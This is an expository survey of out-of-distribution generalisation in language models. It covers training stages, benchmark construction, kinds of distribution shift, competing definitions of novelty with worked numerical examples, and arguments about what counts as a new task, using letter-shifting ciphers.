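# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models: what counts as a novel task and how test distributions are constructed

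## How language models are trained and tested

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on material unlike its training data. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which a source produces each possible text, or each possible pair of an input and its correct output. For example, a film-review website produces the phrase "a moving performance" quite often and a paragraph of tax law almost never. Test material is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The distinction is easy to apply to a program that sorts photographs of dogs by breed, because a picture of a cat is clearly outside the training distribution. Because developers train language models on a good part of the public internet, it is hard to say what would be outside their training distribution,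 and harder to show that a given test is.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and computes the probabilities again.

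Common English words are mostly single tokens. Rarer words break into several, as do many words in other languages. Even a word that never occurs in the training text breaks into familiar pieces ("lower" into "low" and "er"), down to single letters if necessary. A language model therefore hardly ever receives an unknown symbol, unlike a dog-breed classifier that is given a picture of a cat. When a text is new to the model, the novelty is nearly always in how familiar tokens are arranged.

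During training, the developers' software runs through a text and at every position compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, averaged over all $T$ positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word in the text is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. The correct answer is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data, which is a large part of why training sets could grow to their present size.

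Next-token prediction also covers tasks that do not look like prediction. Likely next tokens after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" are "Charles" and then "Darwin", because web pages contain many questions followed by their answers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that web text also contains sentences with their translations and documents with their summaries. A model's training data therefore include worked examples of tasks that nobody set out to teach it.

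### The stages of training

Developers call the first and largest stage pretraining. It consists of next-token prediction on an enormous mixed body of text, mostly from the web, with books, encyclopaedias, academic papers and computer code added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the resulting distribution as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j,$$

where each $P_j$ is the distribution of one source, such as Wikipedia, and $\alpha_j$ is that source's share.

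A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model produced "The small dog crossed the road." Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model generates answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems, and a program rewards the correct ones. This stage has no fixed training text, because the model learns from the answers it generates to problems the developers choose.

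Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term had no standard definition and proposes using it for any phase between the two, typically one that trains on more specialised data (code, mathematics, text in the form of instructions) with some general text still mixed in.

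The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few cases where outsiders can inspect the data from every stage, in this case for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion. A further stage on long documents took 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. The stages also overlap more than their names suggest, since Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for post-training.

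After training, the parameters stay fixed, and a user steers the model through the prompt, the text given to it as input. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared "zero-shot" prompts, with only an instruction, "one-shot" prompts, with one worked example, and "few-shot" prompts, with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On most tasks, accuracy rose with the number of examples, although no parameter changed. They called this in-context learning, and whatever the model gains from the examples is lost when the conversation ends.

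"Learning" may be too strong a word for what a model does with examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 a new task or helped it recognise one it had already learned in pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, so at least part of the examples' effect must come from showing the kind of task and the form of the answer.

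### Random splits and benchmarks

In the classical way of testing a model, researchers collected one set of items (an item is one input with its correct answer), shuffled it, trained the model on one part and held back the rest as a test set. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review covering more than 400 papers on language processing, describes this random split as common practice for decades. The two parts share no items, but both come from the same source.

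With a random split, a model that had only memorised its training items would do badly on the held-back ones, unless the collection contained many duplicates. The test score is also a fair estimate of accuracy on further items from the same distribution, because chance alone decides which items land in the test set. The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the true accuracy and $n$ is the number of test items. For 90% accuracy and 1,000 items, it is about one percentage point.

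A model's score on a random test set guarantees nothing about its performance on a different distribution. Suppose that 95% of the film reviews in a collection give their verdict in plain words, while 5% use a negation, as in "The movie wasn't that great". Suppose also that a classifier that counts positive and negative words gets every plain review right but only a fifth of the negated ones. It scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96 on a random test set from this collection, but 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 on a website where half the reviews use negations. The random test set could not reveal this drop because it had the same proportions of plain and negated reviews as the training set.

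Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. But Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which models with the best scores on random splits relied on simple shortcuts, or did worse when the text came from a different genre, topic or group of writers.

A benchmark, such as GLUE, is a shared set of test items with a scoring rule that lets laboratories compare their models. MMLU, a common benchmark for language models, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from medicine to law. The test also depends on how the questions are presented and scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Two laboratories using the same MMLU questions are therefore running different tests if one puts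 five worked examples before each question and the other puts none.

### Why the classical picture fails for pretrained models

The guarantees of a random split all come from shuffling one collection before dividing it in two. The MMLU questions and a model's pretraining text have separate origins, so those guarantees don't apply, and the two could be related in almost any way.

Identifying a model's training distribution would require looking through its training data. Current models train on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, which is more than anyone can read, and outsiders cannot search the data for most models. Companies that offer a model only through a website or app do not disclose the details of its training. Even when a model can be downloaded, its training data may not be public. Ettinger and colleagues complain that leading open research on reinforcement learning builds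 on models whose developers released the parameters but not the pretraining and midtraining data.

Web crawlers collect text without regard to what researchers will later use as a test. The text may contain the test items themselves (contamination), thousands of very similar items, or nothing similar. In later stages of training, developers can deliberately choose data close to a known test. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the post-training data of SmolLM3, a small open model, include exercises built on the rules of IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and synthetic questions derived from the training part of GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. This is legitimate training, but it means that a good IFEval score should be interpreted differently for SmolLM3 than for a model trained without such exercises.

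*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for large pretrained models, and reports an experiment that avoids this problem by using a small model trained from scratch. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no misspellings. The experimenters fed the text to the model character by character, so that a typo could not also change how words break into tokens. They then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words in the test stories. These typos lie outside the training data, and the experimenters can control how much the test stories differ from it by changing the percentage. However, the experiment shows its result only for a toy model.

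Absence from the training data is too weak a criterion for calling a task novel for a large model, because it is so easy to write a text that meets it. For example, one question defined a "fnurzle" as a round, pink, sparkly, noisy object of corrugated glass, 2.5 inches across, and asked what happens when someone standing in a living room holds one and lets go. The question was almost certainly in no training set when someone first put it to a language model, and adding more adjectives would make this even more likely. The model still answered sensibly that the fnurzle would probably shatter on the floor, perhaps with some noise, and that the pieces might scatter or roll.

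It is easy to produce a sequence of tokens that does not appear in the training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10<sup>13</sup> of them. Nearly all the possible sequences are gibberish, but if only one in 10<sup>60</sup> made sense, 10<sup>34</sup> would remain. People routinely produce new sequences when they type a few sentences into a chat window, and nobody is surprised when the model handles them.

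Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on made-up words. They gave the model a definition of each word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it produced a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but gives the invented verb a past tense. The trial was informal and used only a handful of words, though they kept every result.

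Although the question's exact wording is new, most of its other features are common in training data, which could explain such answers. "Fnurzle" breaks into familiar tokens, and the web has many descriptions of dropped glass and many texts, such as textbooks and contracts, that define a term and then use it.

Calling a test out-of-distribution for a language model means very little until we know which data the test differs from, how it differs, and how anyone could check. A request in the form of an instruction may be rare in pretraining text but very common in post-training. *At the Edge of Understanding* counts typos, unusual styles of language and jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's safety training) as out-of-distribution input, though these have little in common beyond the name. A sceptic can search Olmo 3's training data, but with most commercial models the tester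 has to argue from indirect evidence. These questions matter because people judge what a model can do, and whether it is safe to use, from its behaviour on tests, and then give it work that no tester foresaw.

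## What out-of-distribution means for text

Two sources of text can differ in the inputs they produce, in the outputs that are correct for those inputs, or in both. With $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct output, any distribution over such pairs splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the frequency of each input, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each output given that input. A task is a rule that determines the correct output for each input, so $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same as long as the task does, even if $p(x)$ changes.

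### Changes in the inputs and in the correct outputs

In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. Suppose 5% of reviews on one film website use a negation, and half do on another. Moving from the first site to the second is a covariate shift, because "The movie wasn't that great" is a negative review on both. Hupkes and colleagues found that the vast majority of the experiments they reviewed dealt with covariate shifts.

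In a label shift, the inputs stay the same and the correct outputs change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Correct outputs can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Some authors call this concept shift. In much of machine learning, "label shift" instead means a change in how common each class is, such as when spam rises from 10% to 50% of all mail but individual messages look the same as before. In Hupkes and colleagues' sense, the same message would have to change from spam to not spam.

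Good generalisation is hard to define under a pure label shift, because nothing in the input indicates which answer the tester wants. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the input. "Mascara review: it doesn't run" and "Software review: it doesn't run" are different inputs, each with its own correct answer, so the label shift becomes a covariate shift. An instruction in a prompt does the same for a change of task, for example by specifying whether a sentence needs a sentiment label or a French translation.

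Hupkes and colleagues call a change in both factors a full shift. One of their examples is adapting a translation system to a new pair of languages.

### Why new text usually means new next-token probabilities

In next-token prediction, the input is the text so far and the output is the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

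If two sources had the same next-token probabilities after every possible beginning, the products of those probabilities would also be the same, and the sources would have the same distribution. Sources with different distributions must therefore differ in at least some next-token probabilities, so a change in $p(x)$ tends to bring a change in $p(y \mid x)$.

Changing the proportions of the sources in a mixture is enough to change next-word probabilities. Suppose a training set contains only software reviews and cosmetics reviews, "It doesn't run" is equally common in both, and the next word is "on" with probability 0.5 in software reviews and 0.02 in cosmetics reviews. If 90% of the reviews are about software, the overall probability of "on" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.452. If 10% are, it is 0.068, although neither kind of review has changed. If the text begins with "Photoshop review:",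 the probability is 0.5 in both mixtures, because only software reviews could begin that way. A long context often makes the source clear, and then the proportions hardly matter.

Next-token probabilities can change from one kind of text to another while the correct answers stay the same. The answer to "What is 7 × 8?" is the same in a textbook and in a chat message, even if the surrounding words differ. The same test can therefore be a full shift if you score every token and a covariate shift if you score only the answer. The correct answers can also change. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that broad pretraining does not stop the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy from changing after deployment, and that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

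### Background and semantic shift

Many changes in $p(x)$ don't affect the part of the text that determines the answer. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of an input into semantic features, which correlate with the correct label, and background features, which do not. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but the words of praise stay roughly the same. A semantic shift occurs when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of the categories it learned.

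They compared two ways of detecting such texts. One detector used a classifier's confidence, and the other used the probability that a language model gave to the text. They further trained both models on in-distribution examples. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution text as stranger than a random in-distribution one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). With film reviews as the training data and Yelp reviews of local businesses as the test data, the language model reached 98.7% and the classifier's confidence only 57.5%. The classifier was about as accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) as on the film reviews (93.8%), so there was no reason for its confidence to fall. Confidence did better on news stories from categories absent from the training data, reaching 78.9% compared with 60.2% for the language model.

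A shift that is easy to detect isn't necessarily hard for the model. Arora and colleagues also used SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The language model told these two apart about as well as it had told film reviews from Yelp reviews (96.7%), but this time the accuracy of a classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on MNLI.

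Whether a feature is background or semantic depends on the task. The difference between "movie" and "book" is background when judging sentiment but semantic when sorting reviews by product. A general-purpose language model has no single set of labels, so a tester has to pick a task before separating the two kinds of features. Arora and colleagues also assume that background and semantic features are independent, but real text often violates this assumption, as when "disgusting" is high praise for a horror film.

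### How experimenters produce a shift

Hupkes and colleagues describe the construction of shifted test sets with one general formula. They begin with a base distribution that covers all the data in the experiment and give every item a property $\tau$, such as its length in words. A partition rule $f$ then returns true or false for each value of $\tau$, and each data set is the part of the base distribution for which its rule returns true:

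$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) = p_{\text{base}}(x, y \mid f_{\text{train}}(\tau) = \text{true})$$

$$p_{\text{test}}(x, y) = p_{\text{base}}(x, y \mid f_{\text{test}}(\tau) = \text{true})$$

For instance, $f_{\text{train}}$ might accept sentences of up to 20 words and $f_{\text{test}}$ only longer ones. The property could also be something not visible in the text, such as the date of writing or how quickly the model learned the item during training. In a random split, $\tau$ is the result of a coin toss.

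Texts that differ in one property often differ in others too. Long sentences are more common in contracts than in text messages, so a model that fails on the long sentences in a mixed collection may be failing because of their legal language rather than their length.

How much an experimenter can do about this depends on where the texts come from. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish four sources of shift:

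| Source of the shift | What the experimenter controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | Neither the texts nor the dividing line | Train on film reviews, test on reviews of businesses |
| Split of a natural corpus | The partition rule only | Put the longer sentences of a translation corpus in the test set |
| Generated shift | The texts on one side, usually the test side | Train on ordinary text, test on sentences written to defeat a known shortcut |
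| Fully generated | All the texts and the partition rule | Train on an artificial command language with some combinations held back |

Almost half of the experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed used naturally occurring shifts, and 11% used fully generated data. Artificial data make it easier to say what changed, but they are less realistic. Even so, more than a fifth of the studies with a practical motivation used artificial splits or fully generated data. Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few studies that compared results across sources of shift.

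### Which training stage, and who checked

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular stage of training. Hupkes and colleagues consider pretraining, testing and a possible second training stage between them, often fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on a smaller data set). If a model has a single training stage, a shift can lie between its training and test data. If it has two, a shift can lie between the pretraining and fine-tuning data, between either of these and the test data, or in several of these places at once. Current models have more training stages, so a shift can occur in more places.

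The interpretation of a good result depends on which stage of training the test data is compared with. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the Yelp reviews were out-of-distribution relative to the film reviews used for fine-tuning. But the classifier was built on RoBERTa, a language model whose large pretraining corpus may well have included opinions about restaurants. Its success on Yelp shows that fine-tuning the pretrained model on film reviews was enough to make it useful there, but not that training on film reviews alone would have been enough.

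Hupkes and colleagues use the term assumed shift for a difference between training and test data that a study claims but does not check. The share of such studies grew over the five years they examined, and most of these studies tested a pretrained model without further training. One example is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, which includes several meant to measure generalisation even though the training data of the tested models were not public. Hupkes and colleagues also put the GPT-3 paper in this category because, in their view, it did not extensively analyse how the training data related to the tests.

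The question about the fnurzle is an assumed shift too, since nobody compared it with the model's training data. An assumed shift may well be real, and general knowledge of language sometimes makes it plausible, but a good score is evidence of generalisation only if the test differs from the training data in the way the tester supposes.

### Outside the support

A stricter definition would call a text out-of-distribution only if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, the set of all texts with a probability above zero. This boundary matters mathematically because training examples cannot distinguish between rules that differ only outside the support. Suppose the training data comes from a source of film reviews that never includes any in Welsh. The rule "label each review by its verdict" and the rule "label each review by its verdict, but call every Welsh review positive"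 then agree on every training review, however many are collected. A model may still label Welsh reviews by their verdict, but only because of its design or other data, such as Welsh text from pretraining. The reviews with negations are inside the support, since 5% of the training reviews contained them, and a better learner could have picked up the pattern.

It is unclear what the support of a language model's training distribution is. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define it as the set of sequences that occurred in pretraining. They accept that a model in use will then almost never receive an input in this set. Falling outside the support in this sense is therefore as weak a sign of novelty as the fnurzle question's absence from the training data.

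Alternatively, the support could be everything that the source might have produced. People who write web text might post almost anything, so almost nothing would fall outside the support. Searching a training set can't locate this boundary either, because a text can be inside the support and still be missing from the training set. For example, a text that makes up one in ten billion documents from a source is missing from about 90% of random samples of a billion documents.

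Cen and colleagues also measure how far a prompt is from the nearest training sequence, which makes novelty a matter of degree. Their example of a suitable distance is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ. This would be a poor choice for a sentiment classifier, because "The film was good" differs from "The film was bad" in only one position but from "I loved this film" in all four.

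### Low probability

Low probability alone is a poor test of whether a text is out-of-distribution, because all long texts have a very low probability. If each token of a 200-token message has a probability of 0.1, the message has a probability of 10<sup>−200</sup>. Arora and colleagues found that the probability of a whole text depended heavily on its length, so they used an average per token instead.

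Averaging leaves another problem, because a text can be highly probable and still be nothing like what its source normally produces. Suppose a source produces only the tokens A and B, independently, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable sequence of 64 tokens is all As, which is about 38,000 times as probable as any particular sequence of 38 As and 26 Bs. Yet the source would produce 64 As only about six times in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. It would usually produce sequences with roughly 38 As, because there are far more of them. Arora and colleagues encountered this problem in real text, where repetition raised the probability so much that it easily fooled their language-model detector.

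The probabilities also have to come from a model, because nobody has the true distribution. If a tester uses the model under test, a low probability might mean that the text was rare in training or that the model learned it badly.

*At the Edge of Understanding* measures the model's internal activity instead of probability. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct this activity from a small number of components in a large set. An input counts as unusual if the reconstruction needs many components or is inaccurate. In the toy model trained on stories without typos, putting a typo in every word raised the number of active components by nearly 30%. The method seems reasonable for finding inputs that a model processes abnormally, but it doesn't establish whether similar inputs occurred in the training data.

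### Outside the convex hull

A geometric definition treats each training item as a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, predicting for an item inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is extrapolation. Many people think neural networks are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation.

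In high dimensions, almost every new point counts as extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about $N$ random points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that another random point in the ball lies inside the convex hull of the $N$ points goes to 0 if $N$ is smaller than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if $N$ is larger. This threshold is about $10^{13}$ points for 100 dimensions and about $10^{74}$ for 512.

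They found the same pattern in real images. A trained network represented each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. These were the ordinary test images, on which such networks do well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had also noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even if training and test items come from the same distribution. So lying outside the hull doesn't show that an item comes from a different distribution or that it is difficult.

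Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that this was the wrong space for drawing a hull. He took small image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 numbers and compressed these to 8, or even 4, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Even there, closeness to individual training images predicted correct answers better than lying inside the hull did.

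If all the data lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is outside the polygon formed by the old points but between two of them along the curve. Both sides agree on this geometry, but Balestriero and colleagues call this case extrapolation and Bonnasse-Gahot calls it interpolation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also favours the view that most such cases are interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie.

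For text, the hull is even less informative. The simplest way to turn a text into numbers is to give each position a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for the rest. A weighted average of different texts then contains fractions, so it can't equal another text. Any text that isn't in the training set word for word therefore lies outside the hull, and applying the definition amounts to searching for exact copies.

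The answer can change with the representation, as arithmetic shows. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* recalls an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a network trained on even numbers handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones. As a quantity, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary notation all even numbers end in 0, so averaging them digit by digit can't produce a number that ends in 1. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a related test, in which a small language model learned binary addition and multiplication. Withholding a block of problems that were close together in value lowered accuracy on that block by 4 to 6 percentage points, while withholding problems that were close together as strings of digits barely affected it. For this model, at least, a gap in the values mattered more, even though its input consisted of digits.

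### Total variation and an upper bound on error

Total variation distance compares two whole distributions instead of placing individual texts. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event $A$:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use it in a theorem about chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They argue that such reasoning works near the training distribution and breaks down away from it, and they offer the theorem as the theoretical foundation for this view. For a loss between 0 and $B$, it states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

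$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training items and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions.

Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the middle term alone is at least $B$. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the inequality is then true of every model and carries no information. Distances above one half are normal for text. Compare the source that produces A and B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to one that produces them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. For a single token, the distance is 0.1. For $n$ independent tokens, a standard inequality puts it at no less than $1 - \rho^n$, where

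$$\rho = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.995.$$

This gives a distance of at least 0.28 for 64 tokens and at least 0.99 for 1,000. The exact distance for 64 tokens is about 0.58, because the probability that a sequence has 36 or more As is about 0.77 under one source and 0.19 under the other. Small differences at every token add up, so long sequences from the two sources are almost perfectly distinguishable. Real sources of text differ more than these two do.

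A large distance between two distributions need not lower accuracy, as the film and Yelp reviews show. A detector separates them with an AUROC of 98.7%, which requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.84. The inequality is uninformative at that distance, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on film reviews.

Even an informative upper bound on the error could not show that a model must fail, because that would require a lower bound. A model that had learned to multiply correctly would have zero loss on every distribution of multiplication problems, however far from its training data, and would still satisfy the upper bound.

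The theorem's constant is also twice as large as it needs to be, because for a loss between 0 and $B$, the shift can add at most $B\Delta$. Halving the constant would make the bound useful for 64 tokens if the other terms were small, but hardly for 1,000.

The proof has a more serious gap in its last term, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. It applies to a model's losses if the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, but Zhao and colleagues apply it to a model trained on that same sample, whose parameters depend on all $n$ items. A model that stores its training items and answers everything else wrongly has a training loss of 0. If new items rarely repeat old ones, its true loss is close to $B$ even with no shift, yet for 10,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$ the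 theorem would imply a loss below $0.013B$.

The standard fix is to measure $\hat{R}$ on fresh items from the training distribution. Another option is to make the bound hold for all $M$ models that training might have produced, which replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(M/\delta)$. For a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, $\log M$ is about 78 billion, so the last term falls below $B$ only with more than 39 billion independent training items.

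Zhao and colleagues' second theorem limits the probability of success instead of the error, and says that this probability falls exponentially as a problem contains more new elements. But the proof assumes most of this conclusion, because it takes for granted that each new element multiplies the probability of success by a factor below 1. The theorem also has the decline begin beyond a positive threshold of novelty, while the proof sets this threshold to a value that cannot be positive. The case that reasoning breaks down therefore depends on their experiments, in which models had to transform strings of letters in ways absent from their training data.

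## What makes a task new

A request can be absent from a model's training data only because its wording is new, or because it follows a rule that appears nowhere in the data. In the first case, a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the model can generalise. Letter-shifting ciphers are simple enough to let researchers distinguish the two cases. They encode a word by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. For example, a shift of three turns CAT into FDW.

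### Items, wordings, combinations and rules

Suppose a model has learned two operations from many examples: shifting every letter three places forward in the alphabet, and writing a word backwards. The examples always use the same instructions and never ask for both operations at once. The requests below go beyond these examples in different ways.

| What is new | Request | CAT becomes |
|---|---|---|
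| The item | The usual instruction to shift by 3, with a word that was not among the examples | FDW |
| The wording | "Encrypt this with a Caesar cipher, key 3" | FDW |
| The combination | Shift each letter by 3, then write the result backwards | WDF |
| The rule | Shift the first letter by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on | DCW |
| The rule and a primitive | Shift each letter by the number of enclosed areas in its printed capital (A has one, B has two, C has none) | CBT |

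A new word or a new wording does not change the task, because the rule still gives each word the same output. Combining reversal with a three-place shift is strictly a new rule, since CAT now becomes WDF, but the model can follow it by applying two practised operations in turn. Hupkes and colleagues call this ability compositional generalisation and define it as recombining learned elements to map new inputs to correct outputs. Shifting each letter by its position cannot be done by chaining practised operations, because the size of the shift changes within the word. Counting enclosed areas requires a primitive (a basic operation from which harder tasks are built) that the examples never involved.

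These distinctions depend on what you choose to call a primitive. Applying a shift of three nine times moves a letter 27 places, which in a 26-letter alphabet is the same as moving it one place, so a shift of one could count as a new combination of a practised operation with itself. Repeating the shift of three can produce all 26 possible shifts, though nobody would expect a model to compute them this way.

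How hard a new rule is for a model also depends on how the model learned the old one. Suppose one model learned the shift by three as a table of 26 letter pairs, and another learned to count three places along the alphabet. They would give identical answers on every training example. For a shift of four, the second model only has to count one place further, while the first needs a new table.

Researchers use the word "task" loosely. Hupkes and colleagues note that it can refer to a whole problem or to a small part of one, such as using "any" and "ever" grammatically. So "the model generalised to a new task" might describe a move from translation to summarising or a much smaller step.

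### The argument that nothing is new

One argument holds that a model trained on much of the internet cannot face a new task:

1. The training data contains examples of every kind of task that people can put into text.
2. A task is not new to a model if the training data contains examples of its kind.
3. Therefore, no task that people can put into text is new to the model.

The argument depends on how broad a "kind" is. If turning one text into another is a single kind, the first premise is true, but the second is false, because a collection of recipes translated into French contains that kind of task and would not prepare a model for ciphers. If a kind is as narrow as "ciphers that count enclosed areas", the second premise is more plausible, but there is no reason to believe the first. The argument needs a definition of "kind" that makes both premises true, and it isn't clear that there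 is one.

Training data also has an end date. Today's data covers many programming languages, but it cannot include the particular rules of one released next year.

A defender of the argument could reply that AI companies look for valuable tasks at which their models fail and then build training data for those tasks. This probably makes the first premise more accurate with each generation of models. But it also means the earlier data lacked something, so the argument was wrong about the earlier models.

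### The argument that everything is new

The opposite argument starts from the exact text of the prompt:

1. Nearly every prompt of more than a few sentences is a sequence of tokens that does not occur in the training data.
2. A task is new if its exact text does not occur in the training data.
3. Therefore, nearly every such prompt sets a new task.

The first premise is true, but the second is based on confusing an item with a task, because shifting by three is the same rule for every word.

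Testing on new items, as a random split does, rules out memorised answers. If a model trains on a million of the roughly 8 billion seven-letter strings and encodes the others correctly, it has learned something that applies to unseen strings, but that could be the same rule the training examples demonstrated.

A task can also be new when its prompt appears word for word in the training data. Suppose the training data contains the request "Encode CAT in the office cipher" with the answer FDW, and the office later changes the cipher's shift from three letters to five. The correct answer to the same request is now HFY, so a model that reproduces the answer from training gets it wrong.

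### The argument from sufficient training items

A more demanding criterion follows from a definition by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The argument for using this as a criterion of novelty is:

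1. If learning to solve some training item is enough to solve a test item, a correct answer may show only that the model learned the training item.
2. Success on a new item has to show more than that.
3. Therefore, an item is new only if no training item is sufficient for learning to solve it.

This criterion gives sensible results for simple ciphers. A reworded request is not a new task, and neither is applying the cipher to an unseen word if the training items were enough to teach the rule. A task is also not new if the training items pose a more general version of it. For example, a shift by three would not be new if training included an exercise on shifting by any given number.

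Whether a problem is new is less clear when a textbook algorithm solves it. For example, suppose a machine displays one letter. A green button moves the letter three places forward and costs 2 coins, and a red button moves it five places back and costs 3 coins. The cheapest way to get from A to B is to press green twice and red once, which costs 7 coins and takes the display from A to D, G and then B. Dijkstra's algorithm, which textbooks teach with road maps, finds this answer if you treat letters as towns and button presses as roads. It works by repeatedly extending the cheapest route found so far.

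Suppose the training data includes such a textbook exercise but nothing about letters and buttons. The puzzle is probably not new by the standard of Spiesberger and colleagues, who instructed language models to classify a training item and a test item as duplicates if the training item supplied the insight for the test problem. They found that such duplicates were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3.

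But a student who can apply Dijkstra's algorithm to a road map may not notice that the letter machine can be treated as a road map. If noticing this is part of solving the puzzle, the exercise was not enough to solve it and the puzzle is new. The puzzle is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can recognise where a known algorithm applies, but a poor test of whether it can invent one.

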